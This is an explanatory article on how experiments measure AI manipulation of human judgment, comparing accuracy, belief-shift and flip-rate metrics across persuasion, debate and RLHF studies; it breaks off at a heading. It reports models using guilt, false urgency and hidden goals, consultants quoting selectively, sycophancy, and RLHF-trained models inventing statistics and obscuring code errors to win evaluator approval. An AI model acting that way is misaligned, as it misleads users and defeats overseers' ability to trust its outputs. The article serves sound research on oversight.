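# Metrics for measuring manipulation in experiments on AI influence over human judgment

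## What an influence experiment records, and what would count as manipulation

Experiments on AI influence measure how far contact with an AI system changes what people believe, how sure they are, and what they do. The contact is usually a text conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. According to King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind uses such experiments as the basis for testing its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation.

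Influence experiments usually produce a number, such as the average change in opinion, the share of correct answers, or the rise in confidence. These numbers measure different things, and a skilled teacher and a skilled swindler would get the same score on some of them.

In these experiments, the judge is the human participant who must decide whether a claim or an answer is correct. The adviser is the AI (or, in some comparison groups, the human) that talks to the judge or supplies arguments. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know independently of both. Trivia questions have a ground truth, but the question of whether a country should adopt a given tax does not, or at least not one that an experimenter can look up.

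### The standard design

Most of the experiments follow one plan. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a clean version of it to compare AI models with human persuaders, among them champion debaters:

1. The participant rates agreement with a UK policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. This starting belief is the prior.
2. Software picks a conversation partner at random: an AI or a human who argues for the stance or, for the control group, a chatbot that keeps to a neutral, non-political topic.
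3. The two exchange text messages for between two and ten turns. The median conversation with a persuader ran to six turns and 14 minutes.
4. The participant rates the same stance again.
5. The experimenters compare the average final rating of the people who met a persuader with the average final rating of the control group. The gap, in percentage points, is the persuasive effect.

In the last step, the statistical model adjusts for each participant's first rating. A participant's belief shift is the second rating minus the first, with the sign set so that movement toward the adviser's side is positive.

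Even when every participant rates the stance twice, an experiment needs a control group. People may reconsider simply because someone has asked them the question, and on some topics the experience of chatting with a machine could change their minds whatever the machine wrote. The second possibility was a concern for Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) in *DeliberationBench*, because six of their twelve topics were about how AI chatbots ought to behave. They assigned about a quarter of their 4,088 participants to chat with the same models about travel. If those participants had shifted in the same way as the rest, the discussion of policy could not have been the cause.

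The choice of control group changes what a measured effect means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Instead of talking to a chatbot, the control group flipped over cards with short statements that favoured one side, as the model did. The comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and leaves out the effect of the one-sided arguments themselves. Persuasive cards therefore make the model look weak, which may be part of the reason the measured effects were smallest on health questions. A five-point effect relative to these cards is a different finding from a five-point effect relative to a chat about travel.

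Nothing described so far requires a question to have a correct answer. When the question is about a policy stance, experimenters can measure whether people changed their views, but not whether they moved toward the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore used a quiz. Judges answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or wrong answer, and told only the adviser which. An adviser's assigned position is the answer or view it is instructed to argue for, whether true or false. The judges knew that the adviser's input might or might not be helpful. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone as a control group. The experimenters could use the same answers to measure both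 how often judges chose the answer the adviser argued for (compliance) and how often they chose correctly (accuracy).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used both ground truth and ratings taken before and after judges interacted with AI. Each judge rated a claim about COVID-19 as true or false, with a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of exchange with AI, and then gave a verdict and confidence again. Experts had checked the claims against scientific journal articles. In one arm, two AI debaters argued opposite sides. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI argued for an assigned position, which was correct half the time.

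Experimenters also collect more than ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that self-reported attitudes may miss part of what drives real changes in behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues asked their participants for a commitment, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. That is a lot for one conversation, but a rating taken minutes afterwards overstates the lasting effect.

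### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The design detects influence in a broad sense. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as an AI convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This definition covers both a pupil who learns long division from a chatbot and the victim of a scam, so identifying manipulation requires a further criterion.

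El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, supplied the distinctions on which the Google DeepMind experiments rest. Influence, their widest term, includes coercion, which works through threats and the like, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. It also includes persuasion, which shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could in theory resist. Persuasion in turn comes in two forms:

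- Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

On this scheme, deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. Manipulation does not always involve deception, because an adviser can play on someone's fear or guilt without causing any false beliefs.

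Other writers define these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. The formal definition by El-Sayed and colleagues has no such condition, and they note that philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be covert. Gausen treats deception and persuasion as separate capabilities that often occur together, and reserves deception for deliberate and strategic misinforming. El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by how it is likely to work on the reader, so they don't have to determine what a language model intends. Akbulut and colleagues adopt the scheme but describe manipulation as deliberate. Intent is less of a problem in their experiments because the experimenters write it into the model's instructions. In both AI arms, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant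 toward one option. It was also explicitly told to use manipulative tactics in one arm and not to deceive in the other.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. If the client takes up running, a before-and-after rating cannot show how much each tactic contributed.

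The same scheme separates process harm, which lies in how the influence works, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person ends up believing or doing. Manipulation always involves process harm because it bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning, and this injures their autonomy even if no outcome harm follows. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm when someone lacks a relevant fact. For instance, good arguments may convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when they don't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

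Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by counting how many of the model's messages contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second language model labels the messages. They measure outcome harm by changes in belief and behaviour relative to the card-reading group. Explicitly telling the model to manipulate people produced many more cues but often did not change more minds.

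The paper defines its outcome measure as "persuasive efficacy", because honest arguments may have caused some of the changes, although it also uses the term "manipulative efficacy" elsewhere. The caution in the definition is justified and could go further. Under the paper's own definition, an outcome is harmful only if the change runs against the person's interests. Research ethics rules out causing real harm, and the tasks involved contested policies, a choice between a safe fund and a risky one, or a choice between a fast-acting food supplement with side effects and a slower, milder one. A participant who moves from the safe fund to the risky one has changed position, but the measure does not include the facts needed to tell whether that person is worse off.

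### What people would conclude if better informed

Judge accuracy, belief shift and confidence all describe outcomes, so interpreting them requires a standard for telling a good outcome from a bad one. A usable standard is that influence is suspect when it moves people away from what they would conclude if they kept their own values but had more of the relevant facts and enough time to weigh them.

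An earlier, practical version of this idea is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Hewitt and colleagues, who use such polls as a benchmark for AI influence, describe the aim as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. One advantage is that people who disagree about tax policy can assess a chatbot that discusses it without first settling their disagreement.

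*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, sets out a related three-part standard. An interaction disempowers a person to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic, or their actions less in line with their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that fails to express what they think. A change in behaviour counts as disempowering only if it involves one of these three kinds of harm. The better-informed standard covers the false belief about scrubland well, but it is weaker on the pressure over values, where the person may lack no relevant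 fact.

The standard also conflicts with the definition of manipulation in some cases. A doctor who uses invented statistics to frighten a patient into a correct belief about smoking has manipulated the patient, even though better information would have led to the same belief. The cook who was given good arguments but has an allergic child was not manipulated, yet still makes a choice that fuller information would count against. The standard can therefore only mark an outcome as "suspect", meaning that the process behind it needs to be examined.

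The larger problem is that nobody can observe what a person would have concluded if better informed. A control group shows only what people would have believed without the adviser, and they may be poorly informed. Every outcome metric therefore uses an observable substitute for the better-informed judgment, and each substitute can fail.

Belief shift measures how far and in which direction a person's belief moved, but not whether evidence or pressure caused the change. This limitation matters in practice because, in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

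Accuracy is a closer proxy for how well informed a person is, because on a factual question more information should generally bring them nearer to the truth. But a judge who copies a reliable adviser will score well without understanding the question, and will repeat the adviser's mistakes. Well-informed people can also be wrong when the available evidence is misleading. Confidence is a worse proxy, because someone who learns how contested a question is should become less sure.

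Asking people whether they found the conversation helpful does not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who gave feedback gave positive ratings more often than the baseline to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower. When a question has no ground truth, experimenters must find some other way to estimate what people would judge if they were better informed. They could use a deliberative poll, but somebody still has to choose its briefing materials.

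### The three-adviser example

An invented data set lets us compare the metrics on equal terms. A judge estimates the probability that each of 100 claims is true, when 50 are true and 50 are false. Before any advice, the judge gives 0.6 to 30 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, and 0.4 to the other 50. The judge therefore has some knowledge of the claims but is unsure about all of them.

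This judge then takes part in three separate experiments, each with a different adviser and the same starting point. The informing adviser argues for the truth on every claim. The one-sided adviser argues "true" every time. The agreeing adviser endorses whatever the judge already leans toward. Without an adviser, the judge would repeat the first ratings exactly, so the adviser causes all of the change in each experiment. For simplicity, no rating crosses 0.5 in the direction opposite to the adviser's argument.

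| | Rating on the "true" side | True claims there | False claims there | Rating on the "false" side | True claims there | False claims there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| After the informing adviser | 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
| After the one-sided adviser | 0.6 | 40 | 32 | 0.4 | 10 | 18 |
| After the agreeing adviser | 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 |

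The table contains only outcomes. The ratings would look the same whether the one-sided adviser made the best honest case for each claim or made up its sources. But because every claim has a ground truth, we know that better information would lead the judge toward high ratings for the true claims and low ratings for the false ones.

The informing adviser moves ten true claims to the "true" side and ten false claims to the "false" side. The judge also becomes more confident on every claim, which is a drawback when the advice fails. Ten true claims end at 0.2 and ten false ones at 0.8, so the judge is still wrong about those 20 and more confident than before.

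The one-sided adviser ignores whether a claim is true. The judge's probability that a claim is true rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for ten true claims and twelve false ones, and doesn't change for the rest. The judge says "true" more often but is no more confident than before. The closest real case is the consultant in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. It also argued for a position that was correct half the time, but its assigned answer was sometimes "true" and sometimes "false".

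The agreeing adviser finds out which way the judge leans and approves. The judge's answers stay on the same side, but every 0.6 becomes 0.9 and every 0.4 becomes 0.1, whether the claim is true or false. In language models, fitting the response to the user's view, whether or not it is correct, is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how sycophancy can influence a perfectly reasonable person. The AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, whereas a fair sample would have included some that do not. The user treats the examples as ordinary evidence and grows more certain, even though examples chosen to fit a hypothesis don't test it.

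## Judge accuracy against ground truth

Judge accuracy is the share of claims that a judge gets right. It depends on the judge's discernment, but also on which claims the experimenters chose and how often the adviser happened to be right. Either of the last two can make a useless adviser look good.

### Hits and false positives

To compute accuracy, experimenters turn each belief into an answer. A probability above 0.5 counts as "true" and one below 0.5 as "false". Two rates then describe the judge:

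- The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the judge accepts as true.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of false claims that the judge accepts as true.

Let π be the base rate of true claims, meaning their share of the test set. The judge earns πH by accepting true claims. False claims make up the remaining 1 − π, and the judge correctly rejects a share 1 − F of those. So:

accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

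In the three-adviser example, the judge starts out accepting 30 of the 50 true claims and 20 of the 50 false ones. That gives H = 0.6, F = 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 60%. The table shows the same calculation after each adviser. In its last two columns, each H and F stays the same and only the mix of true and false claims changes.

| | H | F | Accuracy, 50% true claims | Accuracy, 80% true claims | Accuracy, 20% true claims |
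|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After the informing adviser | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the one-sided adviser | 0.80 | 0.64 | 58% | 71% | 45% |
| After the agreeing adviser | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

On the balanced set, accuracy clearly distinguishes the informing adviser from the one-sided adviser. Both raise the hit rate equally, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the false-positive rate.

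On a set with 80% true claims, however, the one-sided adviser, who always argues "true", appears to raise accuracy from 60% to 71%. On a set with 20% true claims, the same adviser lowers it from 60% to 45%, although the judge and the adviser behave identically in both cases. Advice changes accuracy by π × (change in H) − (1 − π) × (change in F), where π is the share of claims that are true, H is the rate at which the judge accepts true claims, and F is the rate at which the judge accepts false ones. For the one-sided adviser this is 0.20π − 0.24(1 − π), which is positive whenever more than about 55% of the claims are true. An adviser who always argued "false" would likewise appear to raise accuracy on a test set full of popular myths.

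Using equal numbers of true and false claims prevents participants from gaining accuracy simply by favoring the more common answer. Reporting H and F separately is better still, because readers can then calculate accuracy for any mix of true and false claims. A general tendency to answer "true", known as response bias, raises both H and F, and measures such as d′ separate it from the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

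Even on a balanced set, a small change in accuracy is not evidence of a small influence. The agreeing adviser makes the judge much more confident in every answer, including the 40 wrong ones, but accuracy stays at 60%. The one-sided adviser reverses 22 of the judge's answers, correcting ten and making twelve wrong, so accuracy drops by only two points.

### Copying an adviser who is usually right

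A second base rate concerns the adviser. Let q be the share of cases in which the adviser is right, R the judge's accuracy in those cases, and W the judge's accuracy in the cases where the adviser is wrong. Then:

accuracy = qR + (1 − q)W

A judge who copies every answer has R = 1 and W = 0, so they score q, the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who starts at 55% accuracy can gain 20 points by copying, without weighing any arguments.

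Partial deference works the same way. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability c, whether the answer is right or wrong. Then R = c and W = 1 − c, and each additional point of deference changes accuracy by 2q − 1 points. When q is 0.75, ten more points of deference raise accuracy by five points. When q is 0.5, accuracy doesn't change, and when q is lower, accuracy falls. A rise in accuracy may therefore reflect deference to a good adviser.

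A judge is more accurate than the adviser only if the judge rejects more wrong answers than right ones, that is, if (1 − q)W > q(1 − R).

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides data for checking this. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers picked these topics because few participants would know the answers. Participants first gave a probability for their own best guess, then chatted freely with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before giving a final answer and probability. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. The researchers told participants that it was right most of the time, but not always.

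With the model's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. (The paper also gives 56.2% and 69.0%, but those are predictions from a regression model.) The model alone scored 75%, significantly more than the people who consulted it, so they would have been faster and more accurate if they had copied its answers.

Each of the 192 judges faced one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, so W was 37.5%. Given the overall score, R must have been about 82%. This means judges rejected about 100 of the model's correct answers, more than the 72 errors they caught.

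Even the count of 72 catches overstates how well the judges did. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that the model had switched to the right answer in 20 of them. In another 12, the participant had entered the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, had broken the rules by asking an outside source, or had learned nothing useful from the conversation. In the remaining 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. These 40 are about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong.

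The judges' odds on the model's answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. So the conversation gave judges some information about which answers were right, but on average it still pushed them toward the model's answer when it was wrong.

Half of the participants had also read one AI-written argument for each option before the chat. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. But they did worse on the overall Brier score, which penalises stated probabilities for their distance from the truth. The researchers' explanation is that the other group deferred more and was more confident, which improves the score when the model is right three times in four.

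A follow-up study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, seeing GPT-4's answer and argument and spending about 20 minutes per question researching online. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time. One group also received AI-written suggestions on what to look up, and the two groups scored 73% and 74%. Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. Seeing the AI's answer and then doing research looks helpful when compared with the participants' first guesses, but it had no detectable benefit over research alone, although the research-only group was small.

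Outscoring the adviser isn't proof of good judgment either. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model did worse. Both results would make sense if participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy raises W through what the judge already knew, and it stops working once the model knows everything the judge knows.

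The split cannot distinguish a judge who copies the adviser from an adviser who copies the judge. The agreeing adviser endorses the judge's own leaning, which is right on 60 of the 100 claims, so q is 0.6. The judge agrees with the adviser every time, so R = 1, W = 0 and accuracy equals q. A judge who simply copied the adviser would produce the same numbers. Only the judge's answers from before the conversation can show who followed whom. For the informing adviser, q is 1 and W is undefined, because an adviser who never errs provides no data on how the judge responds to errors.

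### Debate and one-sided advice at even odds

Experimenters can set q to 0.5 so that a judge who always follows the adviser scores no better than chance. Most experiments on AI debate do this in their consultancy arm. These experiments are part of research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than those people do.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The AI advisers, built on GPT-4-Turbo, had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. In debate, two copies of the model defended opposite answers for three rounds. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge or a stand-in model asked it questions. To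 make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

In the final test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. In a separate run, people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%.

Khan and colleagues weighted right and wrong consultants equally, so the 78% is the average of R and W. R can't exceed 100%, so W must have been at least 56%. These judges resisted a wrong adviser far more often than Recchia's participants did, but the situations were very different. Khan's judges could rely on verified quotations, while Recchia's participants had been told that their adviser was usually right.

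Khan and colleagues also asked judges for their confidence, on a scale from 5% to 95%. Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancy, and where the two differed after debates, judges were right more often than they expected. Confidence can therefore be used to filter judgments. In non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%.

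In tests that mainly used AI judges, the study found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The consultancy result follows partly from arithmetic, since a consultant who always wins forces accuracy down to 50%. Arithmetic doesn't explain the debate result, because one debater is right in every debate. Accuracy rose because better arguing helped the truthful side more in this task. A smaller test with human judges had similar results. Models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo were less persuasive as consultants, and their debates left judges less accurate.

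*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this generalises across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were AI models, so the results apply to people only by analogy. Stronger debaters again raised judge accuracy, but only modestly. The effect was clearest when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the debaters' strength made little difference. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time.

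They therefore also examined open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. The AI was right on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions across the three types of task. The AI judges agreed with it equally often whether it was right or wrong. This is the uniform deference described above, where accuracy follows q. In open debate, where an opponent argued the other side, the judges did somewhat worse when the AI had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. Yet on the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy gave the higher overall accuracy. Someone choosing a method by that accuracy would have picked the one in which judges were worse at noticing errors.

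The advisers in these studies are several generations old, and more recent work has returned to human judges. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final judgments also correlated more strongly with the truth after debate (0.41) than after consultancy (0.20). The consultants may still have influenced the judges, because when q is 0.5, changes of mind toward the truth and away from it can cancel out, as they nearly do for the one-sided adviser.

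*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these newer studies with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater or consultant. The adviser had no text that the judges couldn't see, so its advantage was its general knowledge and skill. The researchers arranged the sample so that about half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic. Each person saw only one debate or consultation. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again produced no gain (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

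The headline comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the people who saw a debate happened to start ten points lower than those who spoke to a consultant, which left them more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points. The reported percentages suggest groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size a nine-point gap could easily be chance. The rise within the debate group is better supported, with a p-value of .028.

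Carro and colleagues also had some judges answer a second question after the debate, on the same general topic but not one either debater had argued about. Judges could not copy a debater's answer to this question, so a gain in accuracy would suggest that they had learned something. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for that reading.

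Their results also give a reason not to substitute AI judges for people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

### When training teaches a model to look right

In the debate experiments, the experimenters assign an adviser a wrong answer to defend. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could become misleading without such an instruction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that score well. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, training rewards the model for making them.

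Wen and colleagues compared small models before and after such training on two tasks. In QuALITY, the source of the stories in Khan's experiment, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a long text and argues for it. In APPS, it writes a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. They assessed the claim "this output is correct", so F is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted.

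Training barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators' judgments changed much more:

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | F, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
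| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS. The paper's summary gives these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the rise.

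The other two columns, approval and errors, add information that F leaves out. On APPS, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward on QuALITY, errors rose by far more than approval. If the model's accuracy was stable, the evaluators must also have begun rejecting more of its right answers. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

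How much this reveals about ordinary training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code cut the QuALITY stories so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Training under these conditions cannot teach a model to answer correctly, so it can only make the answers sound more correct. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and restored the full stories in the setting with the general reward model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. By their account, the original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators face the same limits.

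The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they examined only one of the three settings in this way. Real evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, so the measured rise in F still holds. But the critics' findings undermine the explanation that normal RLHF caused it. A well-built training run might have produced a model that was both more convincing and more often right.

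### Whether a fall in accuracy proves manipulation

An honest adviser who is mistaken can also lower a judge's accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not prove manipulation. If the judge in the three-adviser example copied an honest adviser who was right on half of the claims, accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%, five times the drop caused by the one-sided adviser.

Honest mistakes can mislead judges more than assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues compared consultants who were told to argue for a wrong answer with consultants who argued for a wrong answer they would have given anyway. The AI judges were less accurate in the second case. The researchers suggest this is probably because questions that fool a strong model are also hard for the judge, whereas consultants are told to argue for wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If so, accuracy in the adviser-wrong cases depends on why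 the adviser was wrong, and a low W is not evidence of bad faith.

Experiments with assigned positions have the opposite problem, because current models are often bad at lying. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which compares human and AI persuaders, dropped six questions on which the model conceded most often. A consultant who concedes gives the judge the right answer, so W is higher than it would be with an adviser fully committed to deception.

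An experimenter could show one group a bare wrong answer and another group the same answer with the AI's argument for it. Comparing the two groups would be more informative than comparing accuracy before and after the advice. Any additional loss of accuracy in the second group would be due to the argument, though the experiment would not show whether the argument was manipulative or just plausible but mistaken.

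To tell whether a wrong judgment came from manipulation, someone has to read what the adviser wrote. Wen and colleagues did this and found invented statistics, selective quotation and programs written in a way that made errors hard to see. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong judgment in their final test. In 74% of the failed consultations, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, often because the consultant quoted only passages that suited its case. That fits the definition of manipulation as misrepresenting information. In another 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without any plausible evidence, and those errors reflect the judge's trust more than the consultant's skill.

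## Belief shift toward an assigned position

Belief shift is the most common outcome measured in experiments on AI persuasion. Researchers can measure it without ground truth, but any movement toward an adviser's assigned position raises the adviser's score, whether or not that position is correct.

### Ways of counting a shift

The usual version is the mean belief shift across judges, in points. If the adviser argues "true", a judge who goes from 40 to 65 contributes +25, and one who goes from 40 to 25 contributes −15.

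Other versions count people or answers instead of points:

- The flip rate is the share of judges who end up on the adviser's side of the midpoint, among those who started on the other side.
- The strengthening rate is the share who move further in the adviser's direction, among those who started on its side.
- The compliance rate is the share of final answers that match the assigned position. It needs no rating before the conversation, which makes it cheap to collect but hard to interpret without a control group.

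Every version of this metric discards information. A flip rate counts a move from 49 to 51 the same as a move from 5 to 95, and does not count a fall from 95 to 55. A mean shift of ten points could come from everyone moving ten points, or from one person in ten moving 100.

The table applies these measures to the three-adviser example, with each claim as one case and each probability as points out of 100.

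| | Mean shift toward the adviser | Flips | Strengthened ratings | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing adviser | +16 | 20 of 40 | 60 of 60 | +20 points |
| One-sided adviser | +4.4 | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 | −2 points |
| Agreeing adviser | +30 | none possible | 100 of 100 | 0 |

The informing adviser moves 60 ratings by 20 points toward the truth, 20 ratings by 40 points toward it, and 20 ratings by 20 points away from it. The average shift toward the truth is (1,200 + 800 − 400) / 100 = 16 points. The one-sided adviser moves 22 ratings by 20 points each, an average of 4.4 points over all the claims. The agreeing adviser moves every rating by 30 points.

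The agreeing adviser has the largest mean shift, although it corrects no answers. The informing adviser raises accuracy by 20 points, but its mean shift is about half as large. The informing and one-sided advisers have similar flip rates, at 50% and 44%, but all 20 of the informing adviser's flips correct an error, while 12 of the one-sided adviser's 22 flips create one. The agreeing adviser has no flip rate because it never argues against the judge, so flip rates alone would not measure its influence.

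Researchers often report flips and similar outcomes as odds ratios. If a share p of a group flips, the odds of flipping are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds in the AI group divided by the odds in the control group, so a value of 1 means the two groups flipped at the same rate.

Odds ratios tend to sound larger than the difference in shares behind them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, which sometimes had demographic information about its opponent. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of pairs, excluding ties. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in odds, since 0.644 / 0.356 is about 1.81, compared with 1 for an even match. A reader who mistook "81%" for a share of people would badly overestimate the effect.

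### From "the AI moved people" to "the AI manipulated them"

Suppose an experiment finds that an AI moved people 12 points toward its side. To conclude that the AI manipulated them to their detriment, one needs three premises:

1. The conversation caused the movement.
2. The movement took people away from what they would conclude if they were better informed.
3. The conversation worked by bypassing or degrading their reasoning, and not by giving them good reasons.

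Causation is the easiest of these to check, but a before-and-after comparison is not enough. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The study kept only participants who rated their chosen theory at 50 or more out of 100. People who score high on one noisy measurement tend to score lower on the next, so some decline could occur without any persuasion. The researchers therefore had 203 participants chat with the AI about something else for comparison, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

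They also checked whether the rating could be misleading. Participants rated a one-sentence summary of their belief, which often included the evidence they had mentioned, so someone could lower that rating because they no longer accepted one piece of evidence, while still believing in the conspiracy. The effect remained when the summary left out the evidence, and also when participants gave their first rating before elaborating on their reasons.

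The premise about direction is false whenever the adviser argues for the truth. The informing adviser shifts the judge's belief almost four times as much on average as the one-sided adviser does, and better information would have moved the judge in the same direction. If an AI talks someone out of believing the moon landings were faked, a large belief shift is the desired result.

Testing the premise about reasoning requires varying how the AI persuades. *Just the Facts* did this with 1,290 believers by removing one possible cause at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, instructed the model to inform rather than persuade, or roughly halved the length of its responses. Only an instruction to persuade without facts and arguments substantially reduced it. Most of the shift in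 these conversations therefore seems to have come from counterevidence rather than from rapport or the AI's apparent neutrality.

Participants changing their beliefs in response to facts is good evidence against manipulation if the facts are accurate. However, participants usually can't check facts they read in a chat window, and invented ones might persuade them just as well. A belief shift measured against a suitable control group is evidence only that the AI caused the shift. The direction of the shift and the method used to produce it need separate tests.

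### The truth advantage

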